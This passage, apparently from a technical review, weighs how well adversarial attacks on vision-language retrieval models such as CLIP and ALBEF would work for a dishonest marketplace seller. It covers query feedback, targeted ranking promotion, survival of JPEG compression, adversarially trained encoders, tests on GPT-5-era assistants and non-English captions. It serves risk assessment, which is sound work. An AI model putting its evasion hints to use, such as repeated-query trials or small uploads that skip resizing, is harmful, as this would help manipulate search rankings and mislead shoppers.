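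A search engine falls between the two cases because it shows the order of results but not their scores. A seller who sees a listing rise from 40th place to 31st learns more than a yes-or-no answer would show, so an attack could use the rank as a coarse score. However, the rank also changes when other sellers add or remove listings, and each trial requires a new upload, so a shop might notice someone replacing the same photograph hundreds of times.

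Hard-label attacks already exist for text alone. Han Liu and Zhi Xu, who later developed HQA-VLAttack with others, published two in 2023.

Even a seller with no gradient estimate could benefit from feedback. Suppose the seller prepares ten altered versions of the photograph, each with the 10.92% chance of success that SGA's images have from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. If the versions succeeded or failed independently, at least one would work in

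1 − (1 − 0.1092)¹⁰ ≈ 69%

of cases. Independence is far too generous, because a photograph that resists one version probably resists the others, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 11% and 69%. It is still a reason to treat transfer rates as a lower limit for an attacker who can check the results. A useful test would report the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, so that a shop could compare the curve with its own upload limits.

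### Appearing under the wrong search

The rucksack seller needs a targeted attack. Let q be the query "leather briefcase", D the shop's clean gallery and F the k photographs that the victim ranks highest. The attack succeeds when

v′ ∈ F(q, D ∪ {v′})ₖ, with ‖v′ − v‖∞ ≤ εᵥ.

Getting the rucksack into the first ten results is much harder than meeting the condition the retrieval papers use. An untargeted attack at rank 1 succeeds when any one wrong item outranks all the correct ones. If the shop stocks 200 briefcases that all score well, the rucksack has to outscore at least 191 of them. In image classification, Wang and colleagues allow untargeted attacks ten steps and targeted ones 300, which suggests how much extra work is involved.

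None of the main retrieval attacks aims at a particular wrong result. HQA-VLAttack comes closest by pulling an image towards other images' captions, but it uses about 75 of them at once. Replacing those captions with descriptions of one chosen object, such as a briefcase, would be a small change to the loss, but nobody seems to have published the result. Targeted attacks on commercial assistants show that an attacker can make a model they can't inspect misread a photograph in a chosen way. However, an assistant processes the photograph by itself, so these attacks don't test how it would rank against photographs of real briefcases in a search engine.

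This gap matters because promotion is probably the most common reason a seller would attack a search engine. The existing retrieval rates are therefore close to irrelevant for the rucksack seller, and using them to estimate the risk would very likely exaggerate it.

### What happens to the photograph on upload

Ren and colleagues tested JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels on images computed on ALBEF and sent to CLIP-ViT. These are the image-to-text success rates at rank 1.

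| Attack | Unprocessed | JPEG | Fewer colour levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39% | 32.64% | 33.01% |
| DRA | 36.69% | 34.60% | 34.97% |
| SA-AET | 37.81% | 37.06% | 35.71% |
| SimVLA | 52.52% | 49.69% | 50.67% |

No attack lost as much as three points against these defences, and SGA gained slightly. Ren and colleagues conclude that the defences perform poorly because the models depend on the match in meaning between text and image.

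A simpler explanation is that the captions still contained their altered words, which account for most of SGA's success on this pair of models. Even if compression had erased SGA's pixel changes, its success rate would probably have stayed at about 27%. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether a 2/255 pattern survives an upload. A test from ALBEF to TCL with clean captions would be far more informative, because SGA's images alone have a sizeable effect there.

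JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine, faint variation, which makes up most of a small perturbation. Some of the attacks on assistants survive compression well, but they change pixels by up to 16/255, eight times the usual limit in retrieval. The knife seller's chance of success after compression is probably lower than any published image-only success rate.

Resizing has had more testing, though only incidentally, because every transfer between CLIP and the fused models includes it. Those tests start from an image already at the surrogate's input size, but a phone photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide, and a shop will shrink it to a fraction of that width and perhaps crop it. The seller could avoid some of this by uploading a small square picture, if the shop accepts one.

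### Victims trained to resist attacks

A shop could also use a hardened version of CLIP, such as TeCoA or FARE. Ren and colleagues attacked both using ALBEF as the surrogate.

SimVLA's 64.60% on TeCoA and 52.52% on ordinary CLIP-ViT almost certainly have different denominators, so the higher figure doesn't show that TeCoA's training made the model more vulnerable. Every image-to-text rate on the hardened models is a whole multiple of 0.1%, as it would be if the denominator were all 1,000 photographs. The rates on ordinary CLIP-ViT leave out the 185 photographs that it got wrong before the attack. The next table counts all wrong answers per 1,000 photographs and assumes that those 185 stay wrong.

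| Victim | SGA | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP-ViT | 449 | 613 |
| TeCoA | 580 | 646 |
| FARE | 416 | 522 |

FARE looks somewhat safer than ordinary CLIP, and TeCoA looks slightly less safe. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images, and the results don't include the error rates of FARE and TeCoA on those images.

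However, the weaker attacks give a rough upper limit on the two models' errors on clean images, assuming that attacks never turn a wrong answer into a right one. The limit is 531 errors for TeCoA, from SA-AET, and 382 for FARE, from DRA. Under the same assumption, SimVLA caused at least 115 new errors on TeCoA and 140 on FARE, so neither model is immune to it.

Much of that damage probably comes from the altered words, which training against pixel changes does nothing to stop. Results from image classification suggest that changing the images alone would do less damage. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a stronger attack called GRA beats the basic repeated gradient attack by about 50 points on an ordinary network, MobileNet-v2 (83.5% against 33.6%), but by ten points on a classifier trained to resist attacks (49.7% against 39.7%). An image-only retrieval test on a hardened encoder, reported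 with the clean error rate, would show whether the knife seller could succeed.

### Newer encoders

A shop building its search engine in 2026 could choose a newer encoder than the ones studies usually attack, such as one from Google's SigLIP family, which uses a different training objective from CLIP. Studies of attacks on assistants do test newer vision systems, but on a task other than search.

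Ren and colleagues come closest to testing retrieval on recent models. They altered image-caption pairs from Flickr30K, using ALBEF as the surrogate model, and asked multimodal assistants whether each image matched its caption.

| Assistant | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08% | 90.14% | 90.20% | 94.12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60% | 51.12% | 51.38% | 70.58% |
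| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.57% | 61.58% | 61.44% | 72.43% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.44% | 22.86% | 22.66% | 49.53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.70% | 32.20% | 31.50% | 56.40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03% | 19.57% | 19.24% | 45.16% |

An assistant that answers "no" presumably counts as fooled. But if the attack has changed "bicycle" to "vehicle" or "dog" to something else, "no" may be a reasonable or even a correct answer, and a careful assistant would give it more often. DRA and SA-AET use more elaborate image searches than SGA but score only about half as high on GPT-5.5, so the choice of word probably decides most of these cases. All four attacks score above 90% on LLaVA, which may mean that it often answers "no" to unaltered pairs too.

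Repeating the test with clean captions would measure the effect of the image change alone. Until someone does, these figures can't show whether a 2/255 image change affects newer models. Attacks built on an old surrogate may transfer less well to those models, but attackers can also download newer surrogates, so it is hard to guess whether the figures overstate or understate the effect.

### Languages other than English

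These papers use the English versions of Flickr30K, MSCOCO and RefCOCO+, and we found no attack on a search engine in another language. The word attacks would need the most adaptation, because BERT-Attack needs a language model for the target language and HQA-VLAttack needs counter-fitted word vectors for it.

A one-word budget is also not equivalent across languages. In German, "bicycle repair shop" is one word, *Fahrradwerkstatt*, so replacing a single word can remove a phrase that takes three words in English. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the attacker has to decide where each word begins and ends. The same budget could therefore allow a much larger change of meaning in one language than in another, and success rates would differ for that reason alone.

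An attacker can try the same altered photograph against captions in any language. If a shop's model places an English caption and its German equivalent close together, an image that moves away from one should usually move away from the other. This is only a guess, and it is weakest for languages with little training data, where the two captions may lie further apart. Correct captions may also outscore wrong ones by smaller margins in those languages, so a weaker attack could be enough to change the ranking.
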